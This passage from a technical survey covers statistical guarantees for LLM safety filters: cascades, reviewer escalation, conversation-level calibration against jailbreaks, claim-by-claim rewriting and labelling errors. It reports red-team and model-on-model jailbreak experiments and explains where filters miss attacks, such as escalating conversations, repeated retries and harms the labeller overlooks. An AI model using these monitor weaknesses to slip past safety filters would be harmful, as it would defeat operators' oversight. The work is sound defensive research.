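*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls several models for each question and combines their answers by voting. A router scores each model's chance of being right, and *RACER* calls every model whose score passes a calibrated threshold. The loss is 1 if none of those models is right. The pool also includes an imaginary "null" model, which counts as right when all the real models are wrong. If only the null model passes the threshold, the system abstains.

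With seven open models, the sets kept to a 10% target on CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test. Averaged over four tests, voting raised the best router's accuracy from 60.9% to 62.1% and the weakest router's from 57.0% to 60.6%. The method used up to 58.6% fewer calls than asking all seven models. But the voted answers on CMMLU were right only about half the time. A correct model can be outvoted. The loss is also zero when all the real models are wrong and the set contains the null model and one real model, even though the system still returns a wrong answer.

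The RACER guarantee would be more useful for a set of guards than for a set of answers. If a filter blocks an output whenever any guard flags it, as MAS-Guard's most-restrictive rule does, it misses an unsafe output only when every guard misses it. A bound on the risk that all the guards are wrong therefore bounds the miss rate. However, false alarms accumulate across guards, as they do across categories when each category has its own threshold.

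Adding guards helps only if they make different mistakes. Two guards that each miss 10% of unsafe outputs together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) therefore orders models by how many questions each one gets right that the earlier ones missed, then calibrates how many to call. On ten datasets, this method needed a median of 24% fewer model calls than RACER for the same bound on the risk that every called model is wrong.

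### Error budgets in a cascade

A cascade tries models in order from cheapest to most expensive and stops when one model's confidence is high enough. Each stage can have its own conformal guarantee, but the whole cascade may have a higher error rate than any single stage.

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) builds a prediction set of possible answers at each stage. If the set holds exactly one answer, the cascade returns it. Otherwise, including when the set is empty, the question moves on. Each stage's set leaves out the right answer for at most a share α of all questions, so K stages can together return wrong answers to at most a share Kα. To keep the total to at most 5% with two stages, the operator has to set α to 2.5%.

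The worst case arises because a later stage receives only the questions that earlier stages passed on. Suppose a small model answers 80% of questions and a large model is allowed a 5% error rate over all questions. If all of the large model's errors fall on the 20% that reach it, it gets a quarter of those questions wrong. This is a realistic concern because the large model receives the harder questions.

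Dou and colleagues prove a tighter bound of α for the whole cascade if each stage's coverage holds among the questions it settles. Conformal prediction does not guarantee this condition, and they do not verify it. In tests of a two-stage Llama cascade with a 10% target, the error rate of the final sets was 13.0% on one medical test and 12.4% on one science test, both too far above the target to be due to chance. All the results were within the 20% worst-case bound.

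The guarantee also does not cover questions on which no stage reaches a single answer. For these, the cascade falls back on the large model's most frequent answer. On a set of standardised exam questions, a cascade of two Phi models passed every question to the second stage and got 45.7% right, compared with 51.0% for a plain majority vote of the large model's answers. Dou and colleagues attribute the gap to the fallback rule.

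A more direct solution is to calibrate the second stage only on outputs that the first stage escalates. If the operator has fixed the first stage using other data, escalated calibration outputs are exchangeable with future escalated ones, and the usual rank argument applies. This requires more labels. At a distance of three standard deviations in the earlier table, the filter escalates one unsafe output in five, so the operator needs about 500 unsafe examples to get the 99 escalated ones that a 1% target requires.

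*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures each stage's errors as a share of all questions. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate among those 10 is 20%, but it contributes 2% to the total. At most one stage accepts each question, so the contributions add up exactly to the cascade's error rate.

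Their method divides the total budget α into stage budgets α₁, …, α_K. After fixing all the thresholds, it runs the complete cascade on a fresh set of n labelled questions for each stage. Stage k passes if

(wrong answers accepted at stage k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α_k.

The operator uses the cascade only if every stage passes, and otherwise switches to a fallback chosen in advance. Under the theorem, the probability of using the cascade and then accepting a wrong answer to a new question is at most α.

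The proof is another counting argument. Suppose that stage k accepts wrong answers to S of the n + 1 questions made up of the n labelled questions and the new one. By exchangeability, the new question is one of the S with probability S/(n + 1). If it is, the other S − 1 are in the labelled set, so the stage passes only if S/(n + 1) ≤ α_k. The probability that the stage passes and accepts a wrong answer to the new question is therefore at most α_k, and summing these bounds over the stages limits the total error probability to α. The stages' errors do not have to be independent.

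This guarantee includes the times when the cascade fails the check, which count as zero loss. When the cascade passes, its error rate can be as high as α divided by the probability of passing. A cascade with a 50% chance of passing could have an error rate of up to 2α when the operator uses it.

Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three open models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters. They compared the results at a budget of 45%, which is far too loose for a safety filter.

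| Test | Smallest budget passed | Wrong answers accepted at the 45% budget | Accuracy of the cascade | Accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 35% | 16.7% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 30% | 23.7% | 75.3% | 86.7% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 40% | 35.0% | 65.0% | 69.3% |

The middle model alone was cheaper than the cascade and more accurate on all three tests, although each test had only 300 questions. The experiment is therefore a better demonstration of the accounting than of the benefits of a cascade.

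Dividing the budget among the stages shows which stage causes a failure. On MMLU with a 30% budget, the first stage used nearly twice its share and the second about 2.6 times, while the third used only 14% of its share. But with fixed shares, a cascade can fail even if it meets the total budget. On GSM8K with a 25% budget, the three stages together used about 18%, but the cascade failed because the third stage exceeded its 3.07% share by 0.05 percentage points.

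A safety filter could use the same accounting for outputs that are both unsafe and released. If a total target of 0.1% were divided equally among three stages, each stage would need at least 2,999 labelled outputs to meet its share, even with no errors. Sun and colleagues use a separate sample for each stage, but their proof seems to allow one shared sample.

### When the second opinion is wrong

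Most of these guarantees count an escalated item as harmless. The two-threshold filter, for example, counts an escalated output as neither a miss nor a wrongful block. Sun and colleagues assign zero loss to fallback answers and leave joint control of accepted and fallback errors to future work. Kasa and colleagues use a stricter method, in which passing a question to a person does not count as a success and nothing is certified if the whole pool of models cannot meet the target.

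For the complete system, let m be the share of unsafe outputs that the filter releases directly, e the share that it escalates, and r the share of escalated unsafe outputs that the reviewer approves. The miss rate is then

m + e × r.

With the thresholds from the earlier table, m is 5%. If the reviewer approves 10% of the unsafe outputs in the queue, the total miss rate is 7% when the two averages are three standard deviations apart and 10.8% when they are two apart. The total miss rate therefore depends more on the reviewer when the guard is weak, which the filter's own 5% guarantee does not reflect.

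The second opinion may also share the errors of the first. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents debate a question and the system acts automatically only when the prediction set contains exactly one answer. At α = 5%, after three rounds of debate, the conformal step turned only 2 of 4,158 cases into wrong one-answer sets. But this count excludes 586 cases in which all the agents had agreed on a wrong answer.

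To bound the complete miss rate, the operator has to test the reviewer on escalated outputs whose correct labels come from another source, which is difficult when competent people disagree. The exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit for r from the test results. To show with 95% confidence that r is at most 10%, the operator needs at least 29 unsafe outputs from the queue, and the reviewer has to catch all of them if there are only 29. When one escalated output in 39 is unsafe, finding 29 means labelling more than 1,100 outputs. The limit applies only to the queue that was tested. The operator would have to measure r again after changing either threshold, because the change affects which outputs reach the reviewer, and a longer queue may leave less time for each one.

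## Guarantees for whole conversations and streamed text

A chatbot's filter checks many replies in a conversation, so a guarantee for each reply is much weaker for the conversation as a whole. If a filter blocks 1% of safe replies, up to 20% of harmless 20-reply conversations will contain a false alarm, or about 18% if the errors are independent. Misses also add up if the filter only withholds the reply and lets the user try again. If it misses 5% of unsafe replies independently, a user who gets the model to write ten unsafe replies has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one.

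Ending the conversation when the filter catches an unsafe reply prevents these retries. An attack then succeeds only if the filter misses the first unsafe reply. But the 5% miss rate is an average over all unsafe replies, and the first one may be the hardest to recognise, because many attacks begin with innocent questions and escalate. Suppose every attack would produce ten unsafe replies, and the filter misses the first one half the time but always catches the others. Its miss rate is then 5%, but half of all attacks succeed.

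The rank argument fails here because turns within a conversation are not exchangeable. Later turns differ systematically from earlier ones, and each turn depends on those before it. Replies from the same conversation also tend to resemble each other, so 100 conversations with 20 replies each usually provide less evidence than 2,000 unrelated replies.

An operator could calibrate each turn separately, comparing fifth replies only with other fifth replies. However, *From Debate to Decision* notes that separate guarantees for fixed rounds do not cover a system that decides when to stop while running. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, address this in question answering by dividing the total error budget among the turns. For a safety filter, dividing a 5% budget equally among ten turns leaves 0.5% for each, which raises the minimum number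 of calibration conversations from 19 to 199. The operator also has to fix the maximum conversation length in advance.

### Treating the conversation as one example

Treating the whole conversation as a single calibration example is simpler. *Conf-Guard*, a November 2026 paper by Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, does this with a score that the system updates at every turn. A low score indicates danger, the reverse of the usual convention. After the model writes a reply, the system scores the conversation so far before showing the reply to the user. If the score is at or below a threshold λ, the system withholds the reply and ends the conversation.

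To set λ, the operator needs n malicious conversations, each labeled with its first unsafe reply. For each conversation, the operator takes the lowest score up to and including that reply. The rule stops the conversation in time exactly when this score is at or below λ, so each conversation reduces to one number and the usual rank argument applies. The threshold λ is the k-th smallest of these numbers, where k is γ(n + 1) rounded up and γ is the share of attacks the operator wants to stop.

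The guarantee is then:

> In a new malicious conversation, the probability that the user sees no unsafe reply is at least γ.

This includes attacks that fail because the model refuses to help. The paper's proof treats the rule as a case of conformal risk control, or of *Conf-Gen* (2026), which extends that method to sequences and other generated structures.

The theorem requires the conversations to be exchangeable, but the turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way. An attacker can therefore change tactics during a conversation without breaking the guarantee. For example, a developer could hire red teams at random from a fixed pool, ask them to attack the model as well as they can, and calibrate on the results. The guarantee would then cover further attacks from the same pool.

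Ending the conversation, rather than withholding one reply, also makes the calibration data more realistic. Until the filter is triggered, the conversation proceeds as it would without a filter, so conversations recorded without a filter are like those it will screen. If the chat continued after a withheld reply, the user would react to the refusal, and the recordings would include no such reactions.

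Errors can still add up across conversations. With a γ of 95%, an attacker who starts 20 conversations could have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the outcomes are independent. An operator could treat all of a user's conversations in a day as one example, but would then need a calibration set of such days.

### How the conversation guarantee was tested

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem found no existing dataset with all the labels they needed, so they had one language model attack another. They gave the attacker one of 13 known strategies and one of ten topics, and the second model replied. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5. A third source combined attack prompts from human red-teamers with harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. Each source produced two datasets, one with the model's default behaviour and one with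 instructions that made it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

They tested six classifiers on replies and seven on prompts alone, each on six datasets, and found no violation of the guarantee in any of the 78 combinations. Some observed rates fell slightly below the target, but by no more than chance would explain.

The tests could detect only fairly large violations. Each synthetic dataset had 208 malicious test conversations, so with a 95% target, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The 78 combinations also share six sets of conversations, so they are far from 78 independent tests. The guarantee failed in some cases when the test attacks used strategies missing from the calibration set.

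In another test, the guarantee held with as few as 15 calibration conversations, and results with 60 were close to those with all 416. But with 15 conversations, any target above 15/16 (about 94%) makes the filter end every conversation before the first reply.

Three people checked the machine-written labels in a tenth of the attack conversations from the three more compliant datasets. On average, they agreed with 95.5% of the labels, and all three agreed with each other on 90.4% of turns.

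An example in the paper shows that people can disagree about which turn is the first unsafe one. A user asks about sports rivalries, then about "unorthodox" ways for teams or fans to unsettle opponents. The model's reply mentions fans setting off fireworks outside a team's hotel and a basketball coach turning off the hot water in the visitors' locker room. This reply is labeled a jailbreak, meaning that the user got the model to break its safety rules, though many people would probably call it harmless. The calibrated rule stopped the conversation there, while most of the classifiers did not flag it until three turns later, when the user asked about spreading fabricated private information.

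Labelling the first unsafe reply too early makes the threshold stricter, because the filter has fewer turns in which to stop the calibration conversation. If the label comes too late, the threshold is too loose and users may see unsafe replies that the guarantee does not cover.

### The price in harmless conversations cut short

The guarantee does not limit how many harmless conversations the filter ends. The researchers therefore set each filter to end 5% of harmless test conversations and counted the attacks that still succeeded, meaning that the user saw at least one unsafe reply. The table shows the results when the filter can read the reply before deciding. The last column shows the target γ that produced each result.

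| Source of attacks | Model's behaviour | Attack success, best classifier alone | Attack success, best calibrated rule | Target γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | more compliant | 56.2% | 47.2% | 44.5% |
| Human red-teamers | default | 31.4% | 19.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemini | more compliant | 13.0% | 12.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemini | default | 9.6% | 10.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT | more compliant | 3.8% | 3.4% | 97.0% |
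| GPT | default | 5.8% | 3.8% | 95.0% |

The success rate ranged from 3.4% on a synthetic dataset to 47.2% on one built from human red-teaming. On the red-teaming dataset, an operator willing to end only 5% of harmless conversations could ask for a guarantee of just 44.5%. The 47.2% figure comes from 89 attacks, so it is uncertain by about 10.6 percentage points either way, but the gap between the datasets is far too large to be due to chance.

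Allowing more false refusals stopped more attacks. With the same classifier and human red-teaming dataset, attack success fell from 75.3% when the filter ended 1% of harmless conversations to 36.0% at 10% and 19.1% at 15%. Stopping 95% of these attacks would therefore require ending well over 15% of harmless conversations.

The human datasets are probably better evidence about real use because their harmless conversations come from actual users. A language model told to ask clear questions wrote the harmless side of the synthetic conversations, and real chats are likely to contain more material that looks suspicious. Even in the human datasets, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the replies to the attack prompts afterwards, so the attackers could not adjust their prompts to the replies.

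The best calibrated rules combine a classifier's score with a measure of how unusual the reply is. This measure is the average distance between the reply and its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless replies, with each text represented numerically. Using harmless text is practical because chatbot developers can easily collect harmless conversations, while attacks are scarce. Combining scores usually helped, but most of the improvements over the best single classifier in the table are small compared with the margins of error.

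An operator can add the two scores or give each its own threshold. Ending the conversation as soon as either score crosses its threshold keeps the guarantee without correction, because adding a second score can only stop attacks sooner. Waiting until both scores cross requires stricter thresholds, because an attack gets through if either score misses it. For a γ of 95%, each score then needs a target of 97.5%. Both approaches can stop more attacks than the target requires, which helps explain why only 10.1% of attacks succeeded on the default Gemini dataset with a γ of 73.5%.

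The operating points in the table come from trying many values of γ and picking the one that gives 5% false refusals. *Conf-Guard* advises operators to choose γ beforehand instead, based on how much risk they can tolerate.

A filter can also decide before the model writes a reply, which saves computation. The guarantee then concerns the first malicious prompt, and an attack succeeds if the model answers that prompt. At a false refusal rate of 5%, between 1.9% and 61.6% of attacks succeeded in this setting.

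### Checking an answer while the model writes it

A long streamed answer raises the same problem as a conversation because the filter has to check the text repeatedly, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. The filter also has to act before harmful text appears on the screen. An operator can calibrate a stopping rule for complete answers in the same way as for conversations, using the most dangerous score up to the first harmful passage.

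Kang and colleagues replace flagged text instead of ending the answer. Their system, C-SafeGen, was first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and appeared as a paper in October 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The language model writes until it reaches a likely end of a claim, such as a full stop or a new line.
2. A guard model scores the text so far. The system keeps the new claim if the score for "safe" exceeds the highest score for any unsafe category by a chosen margin.
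3. Otherwise, the system deletes the claim, returns to the end of the previous one and lets the model try again.
4. If the model gets stuck, the system disturbs its stored internal state, for example by adding random noise, so that the next attempts vary more.

The analysis assumes that one unsafe claim makes the whole text unsafe, whatever follows. This seems reasonable for weapon-making instructions, but may not hold for an essay that quotes a hateful statement to reject it. A system that checks the text before the rejection appears could delete the quotation.

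The method without step 4 does not, in general, produce the same distribution of answers as generating complete answers and discarding those the guard rejects, although Kang and colleagues state that it does under this assumption. Suppose a model begins in one of two ways with equal probability, and the guard accepts both openings. The guard then accepts 10% of the continuations after the first opening and 90% after the second. If the system discards rejected complete answers, 10% of those it keeps have the first opening, compared with half if it rewrites one claim at a time, because rewriting never changes an accepted opening. Rewriting claim by claim is faster, but it keeps more answers with risky openings.

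The safety certificate does not depend on that result, because it measures complete answers. The operator runs the system on N independently drawn calibration prompts and takes the average risk R̂, where the risk of an answer is one minus the guard's score for "safe". For confidence 1 − δ, the upper bound is the smaller of two numbers, r₁ and r₂, which satisfy

N · h(R̂, r₁) = ln(1/δ)

and

e · P(Bin(N, r₂) ≤ ⌈N R̂⌉) = δ.

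Here h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), Bin(N, r₂) is the number of successes in N trials with success probability r₂, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The first equation is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, and the second is Bentkus's inequality. For example, with 1,000 prompts, an average risk of 5% and 95% confidence, the bound is about 6.6%.

The theorem bounds only the average risk over prompts and answers, because the proof in the appendix applies both inequalities to the expected risk. The printed wording is that the risk of the system's output is at most the bound with probability 1 − δ, which could also be read to mean that 95% of individual answers have a risk below 6.6%. With an average of 6.6%, every answer could have a risk of 6.6%, or up to 13% of answers could have a risk of 50% or more.

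The certificate is calibrated on complete answers, so errors do not add up over claims. However, the guard that supplies the risk scores also selects which claims to rewrite.

Kang and colleagues tested the system on harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, adding text optimised to make two Llama models comply. Their method had the lowest average risk and the lowest certified bound of the six methods compared, which included safety reminders in the prompt and choosing the safest of ten answers. When they certified settings for an average risk of at most 10%, the measured risk stayed below 10% throughout. A wider margin in step 2 gave lower and steadier risks.

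Rewriting individual claims took about seven seconds per prompt, or less than five when the guard reused its calculations for claims it had already accepted. Choosing the safest of ten answers took over 40 seconds.

### How many samples until an unsafe one

Errors also add up when people send the same prompt many times. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt once in 1,000 tries, there is a 10% chance that at least one of the first 105 answers is unsafe. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) shows how to predict a lower limit on the number of answers a model will generate up to and including the first unsafe one. With a target of 90%, the first unsafe answer should come at or after this limit for at least 90% of new prompts.

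Unsafe answers are often too rare to observe. For some prompts, a model might have to produce around 100 million answers before an unsafe one becomes likely. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics common in medical research, deals with a similar problem. If a patient is still alive when a trial ends, researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Similarly, if a model's first 500 answers to a prompt are safe, researchers know only that the first unsafe one comes after the 500th.

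Unlike a medical researcher, an operator can choose how long to observe each case. The method uses this freedom as follows:

1. Train a model to predict how many samples each prompt is likely to need, at several levels of caution.
2. Divide a fixed sampling budget among separate calibration prompts. Each prompt has a known probability of selection, and the system samples the selected ones up to a limit based on the prediction.
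3. Weight each selected prompt by one divided by its probability of selection. A prompt with a 50% chance therefore counts twice, to make up for similar prompts left out.
4. Choose the least cautious prediction for which the weighted share of errors stays within the target. An error means that an unsafe answer came before the predicted limit.

Prompts that need many samples take a lot of compute to test, so the method selects them less often. It also caps the number of samples per prompt, because very large weights would make the estimate erratic. It divides the budget to minimise the average weight.

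The guarantee falls slightly short of the target. If α is the target error rate, w the largest weight and n the number of calibration prompts, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of prompts that meet their limits is at least

1 − α − √((2w² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n).

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. A Llama model with one billion parameters completed each sentence from its first half, and the classifier Detoxify labeled the result as toxic or not. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, a largest weight of 2 and a target of 90%, the formula guarantees about 85.6% at 95% confidence.

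The observed share stayed close to 90% at every sampling budget tested, with little variation over five runs. Dividing the budget without regard to the prompt gave erratic results that missed the target at small budgets. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious on this dataset, but they missed the target in a simulation where most prompts had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of an unsafe answer. Larger budgets allowed higher limits. But even before calibration, training the predictor required 500 completions for each of about 49,700 prompts, or nearly 25 million in total.

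The guarantee does not justify checking prompts less carefully when their predicted risk is low, because the errors could be concentrated among the prompts with the highest predicted limits. It also assumes that prompts are independent draws from one distribution and that repeated answers to the same prompt are independent. In a conversation, each reply changes the next prompt, so a limit for the opening prompt gives little information about how many turns will pass before an unsafe reply.

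## The labels on which a guarantee rests

A conformal threshold limits how often the filter releases outputs that the labeller would mark as unsafe. The labeller may be a person or another model. If the labeller overlooks some kinds of harm, the filter's true miss rate can be far above the certified one.

Suppose a language model labels the calibration set and marks 10% of the truly unsafe outputs as safe, but makes no other errors. Those outputs are then missing from the unsafe examples that determine the threshold. If the filter releases all of them, along with 1% of the unsafe outputs that the model labels correctly, its true miss rate is

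10% + 90% × 1% = 10.9%.

A test on new outputs would still show a miss rate of about 1% if the same model labelled them.

The harm rate among released outputs has the same problem. If 1% of all outputs are unsafe and the filter releases the 10% of them that the model mislabels as safe, these make up about 0.1% of released outputs. A filter with a certified harm rate of 0.1% could therefore have a true rate of 0.2%.

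The size of the gap depends on how the filter handles the mislabelled outputs. The true miss rate is 1% if the filter misses 1% of them, the same share as of the others, and 5.9% if it misses half.

### Random errors and shared errors

If a labeller overlooks unsafe outputs at random, regardless of their scores, the miss-rate guarantee still holds. The calibration set is smaller but remains representative of unsafe outputs.

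Random errors that mark safe outputs as unsafe make the filter too strict, and when harm is rare, the filter can end up blocking most safe outputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and the labeller finds them all but also marks 1% of the safe ones as unsafe. The "unsafe" calibration set then holds 199 outputs, of which 99 are safe. With a 5% target, the filter can release only ten of the 199, so it must block at least 89 of the 99 safe ones. If these 99 are typical, the filter blocks about 90% of all safe outputs. Rechecking the 199 outputs marked unsafe can prevent this, but it would not uncover any unsafe outputs marked safe.

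*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) shows when prediction sets keep their coverage guarantee despite wrong labels. The score measures how poorly a label fits an item. If wrong labels raise these scores overall, the threshold rises and admits more labels, so the sets still contain the correct label at least as often as the target requires. Errors that spread labels more evenly over the categories usually have this effect.

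In one experiment, each photograph's calibration label came from a single annotator, and roughly 5% of these labels differed from the majority label of about 50 annotators. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time. Conformal risk control also met its targets when volunteers labelled the objects in photographs, even though the volunteers missed or wrongly added an average of 1.75 objects per image.

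Einbinder and colleagues corrupted 5% of the labels in a simulation with ten classes, and whether coverage rose or fell depended on the kind of error. Coverage rose to about 94% when they changed labels to other classes at random, but fell below the 90% target when they confused the rarest classes with the most common one. They compare the second case to medical data in which annotators mistake rare abnormal cases for normal ones. Marking unsafe outputs as safe is the same kind of error. They also prove that for any label noise that changes the distribution of labels, coverage falls for some score function.

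Corrections for label noise require some information about the errors. The methods in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) adjust the threshold to make prediction sets less cautious, but they rely on assumptions about how the observed labels relate to the correct ones. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the coverage gap for labels that arrive over time, provided the errors are uniform and their rate is known. The errors are not uniform if a labelling model consistently fails to flag one kind of harm.

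The most dangerous labelling errors are the ones the guard also makes. If both models rely on offensive words to detect hate speech, for example, the labeller marks a hateful statement without slurs as safe and the guard gives it a low score. The filter then releases the statement, and no test with those labels counts it as a miss. Shared errors are especially likely if the developers trained the guard on the labeller's judgments. The certificate by Kang and colleagues is an extreme case, since the guard itself measures the risk. Choosing a labeller from a different developer may help, but only labels from another source can show how many errors the two models share.

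### When annotators disagree

People also disagree about what is unsafe, and majority voting hides the disagreement. If six of ten annotators call an output safe and four call it unsafe, its majority label is "safe". A filter calibrated on majority labels can release every such output, and none will count as a miss.

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in dermatology. For each of 1,949 cases, several dermatologists ranked the plausible conditions from a list of 419 skin conditions. Prediction sets calibrated on the most favoured condition had a target coverage of 73%, but coverage was only 62% when every condition counted in proportion to the dermatologists' support for it. In one case the set left out melanoma, which the dermatologists had listed.

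This result differs from the one for photographs, where imperfect labels raised coverage, because Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on individual opinions and tested against the majority, while Stutz and colleagues did the reverse. Individual opinions vary more than majority votes, so a threshold based on them is more conservative.

As a remedy, Stutz and colleagues propose drawing calibration labels at random in proportion to the annotators' opinions. For a filter, this means that an output that four of ten annotators call unsafe enters the unsafe calibration set with a probability of 40%. The guarantee then applies to a new output and a randomly chosen annotator. If that annotator considers the output unsafe, the filter releases it with probability at most α.

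If only one label is drawn per output, the threshold varies with which labels happen to be drawn. Drawing several labels per output makes the threshold steadier but doubles the proven limit on the error rate to 2α, although the observed rate stays close to α. Stutz and colleagues can bring the proven limit almost back to α by setting aside part of the calibration data for a correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a different construction that guarantees α with several labels.

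In the dermatology test, drawing ten labels per case raised coverage to 73%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. In a safety filter, the equivalent would be more blocked or escalated outputs. The guarantee also averages over annotators, so the filter can still do badly by the standards of a small group. If annotators disagree because the policy is vague, clarifying it is probably better than calibrating on a mixture of interpretations.

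Another approach is to escalate outputs on which people are likely to disagree. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained a small language model to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. If p is the share of annotators who call a comment toxic, they define disagreement as

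d = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

The disagreement d is 0 when all annotators agree and 1 when they split evenly. If seven of ten call a comment toxic, d is 0.6. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels and an interval for d, both with a 90% coverage target. A moderator reviews the comment if the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", or if the upper end of the interval reaches a limit the moderators choose.

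A comment whose true disagreement is above the limit can skip the second check only if the interval misses the true value. Such misses are held to 10% on average over all comments, so if a fifth of comments are above the limit, half of those could still skip the check.

The researchers used public comments from a news-commenting platform and tested on 38,855 of them. Disagreement was hard to predict. With two of the three ways of training the predictor, the intervals had an average width of 0.63 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. To catch 85% of the contested comments, the system also had to flag 56% to 65% of the others. The best version of the third method caught 95% while flagging 40% to 43% of the others, but its intervals contained the true disagreement only 79% of the time. The first check, which sent comments to moderators when both labels remained possible, was more useful. The classifier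 had mislabeled 35% to 42% of those comments.

### When only some outputs receive labels

Villate-Castillo and colleagues used only comments with at least ten annotators, so that they could measure disagreement. This raised the share of toxic comments from 7.9% to 38.5%, and they acknowledge that they did not test the system on a more realistic mix. Safety filters have a similar problem when reviewers label only the outputs an existing filter has flagged.

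Suppose a filter misses 30% of unsafe outputs, and reviewers label the unsafe outputs it catches. The operator then recalibrates the same guard on those labels with a 5% target. The new threshold is higher and releases 5% of the unsafe outputs that the old filter caught, along with all those it missed, so the true miss rate rises to 33.5%. If the operator repeats this every month, each time using only what the latest filter flagged, the true miss rate reaches 58% after ten rounds, although every round appears to meet the 5% target.

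Calibrating on safe items has the same difficulty. Bista and colleagues point out that emails confirmed as legitimate come from automatic clearance, analysts' reviews or customers, and none of these sources gives a random sample. Automatically cleared emails, for example, have low suspicion scores, so calibrating on them alone would make the threshold too low and cause too many false alarms. They recommend matching the calibration set to the traffic on known features, such as the share of emails with full technical headers, but this corrects only for the features the operator thinks to match.

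### Random audits and machine labels

The most reliable remedy is an audit in which people label a random sample of all outputs, including released ones. The audited outputs are exchangeable with future traffic as long as the traffic does not change. The guarantee then depends on the auditors' judgment instead of the labelling model's. The auditors should label each output before seeing the model's label, which might influence them.

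A purely random audit requires many labels when harm is rare. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, finding the 99 unsafe examples needed for a 1% target takes about 9,900 labels. Labeling every flagged output and a random sample of the released ones takes fewer. Each sampled output is then given a weight that reflects how many released outputs it represents.

For example, suppose a filter flags 3,000 of 100,000 outputs and reviewers find 800 of these unsafe. They also audit 2,000 of the 97,000 released outputs and find four unsafe. Each of the four represents 48.5 released outputs, so the filter released an estimated 194 unsafe outputs and its estimated miss rate is 194 / 994, or about 20%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only four examples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 38%. Still, the audit provides some evidence about the unsafe outputs the filter released, which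 labels on flagged outputs cannot provide.

Machine labels can make an audit more precise without being trusted as the truth. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large sample that only a model has labelled with a small sample that people have labelled too. For the harm rate among released outputs, counting unsafe as 1 and safe as 0, the estimate is

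(average machine label in the large sample) + (average of human label minus machine label in the small sample).

The second term corrects the model's average error. Suppose a model marks 0.5% of 100,000 released outputs as unsafe. People label another 2,000 and find 17 unsafe, while the model marks nine of the 2,000 as unsafe, eight of them correctly. The correction is (17 − 9) / 2,000, or 0.4 percentage points, which raises the estimated harm rate from 0.5% to 0.9%.

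The human labels alone would give an estimate of 0.85%, with a standard error of 0.21 percentage points. Adding the machine labels lowers the standard error to 0.16 points, which would otherwise take about 3,300 human labels. The improvement is modest because the model missed more than half of the unsafe outputs.

Poor machine labels can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. If the model marked a random 5% of released outputs as unsafe, the standard error would be about 0.5 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the machine labels in both terms by a weight λ, chosen from the data. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

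The method still assumes that both samples are independent draws from the same distribution and that the labelling model is independent of them, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states. It therefore cannot correct for a human-labelled sample that contains only flagged outputs, or one that the developers used to tune the model. The usual confidence intervals also rely on a normal approximation for large samples, as *PERRY* (2025) explains. In the example, this approximation is rough because people and the model disagreed on only ten of the 2,000 outputs.

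An operator could use these confidence intervals to choose a threshold with Learn then Test, but the guarantee would be approximate. With a few thousand human labels and a very low target, the exact binomial limit on the human labels alone seems safer, even if it is wider.

### When the policy changes

A certificate applies only to the policy that the labellers used. If the operator later adds a rule against reckless legal advice, some outputs that were safe become unsafe, but the old calibration set still labels them safe. Suppose these outputs make up 20% of unsafe outputs under the new policy. A filter with a certified miss rate of 5% could release all of them and 5% of the rest, for a miss rate of 20% + 80% × 5%, or 24%.

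Narrowing a policy can also invalidate a certificate. If the operator drops rules that accounted for half of the unsafe outputs, all the misses might be in the half that remains, so a 5% miss rate could become 10%. Category-conditional guarantees are less affected, because those for categories with unchanged definitions still apply.

After a policy change, the operator may be able to reuse the existing calibration outputs. Labellers can relabel them under the new policy, including those they had marked safe, and the operator can then compute a new threshold. An operator who kept only the unsafe outputs can't do this after broadening the policy. Guards that take the policy as input at run time, such as Shieldstral, also have to rescore the calibration outputs, because new wording can change every score. Changing the labellers or their instructions can have the same effect as changing the policy,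 so a certificate should record who labelled the calibration set and which version of the policy they used.

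## Exchangeability and what is lost when it fails

Conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, which a change in traffic can break even when the guard, labels and policy stay the same.

### What exchangeability requires

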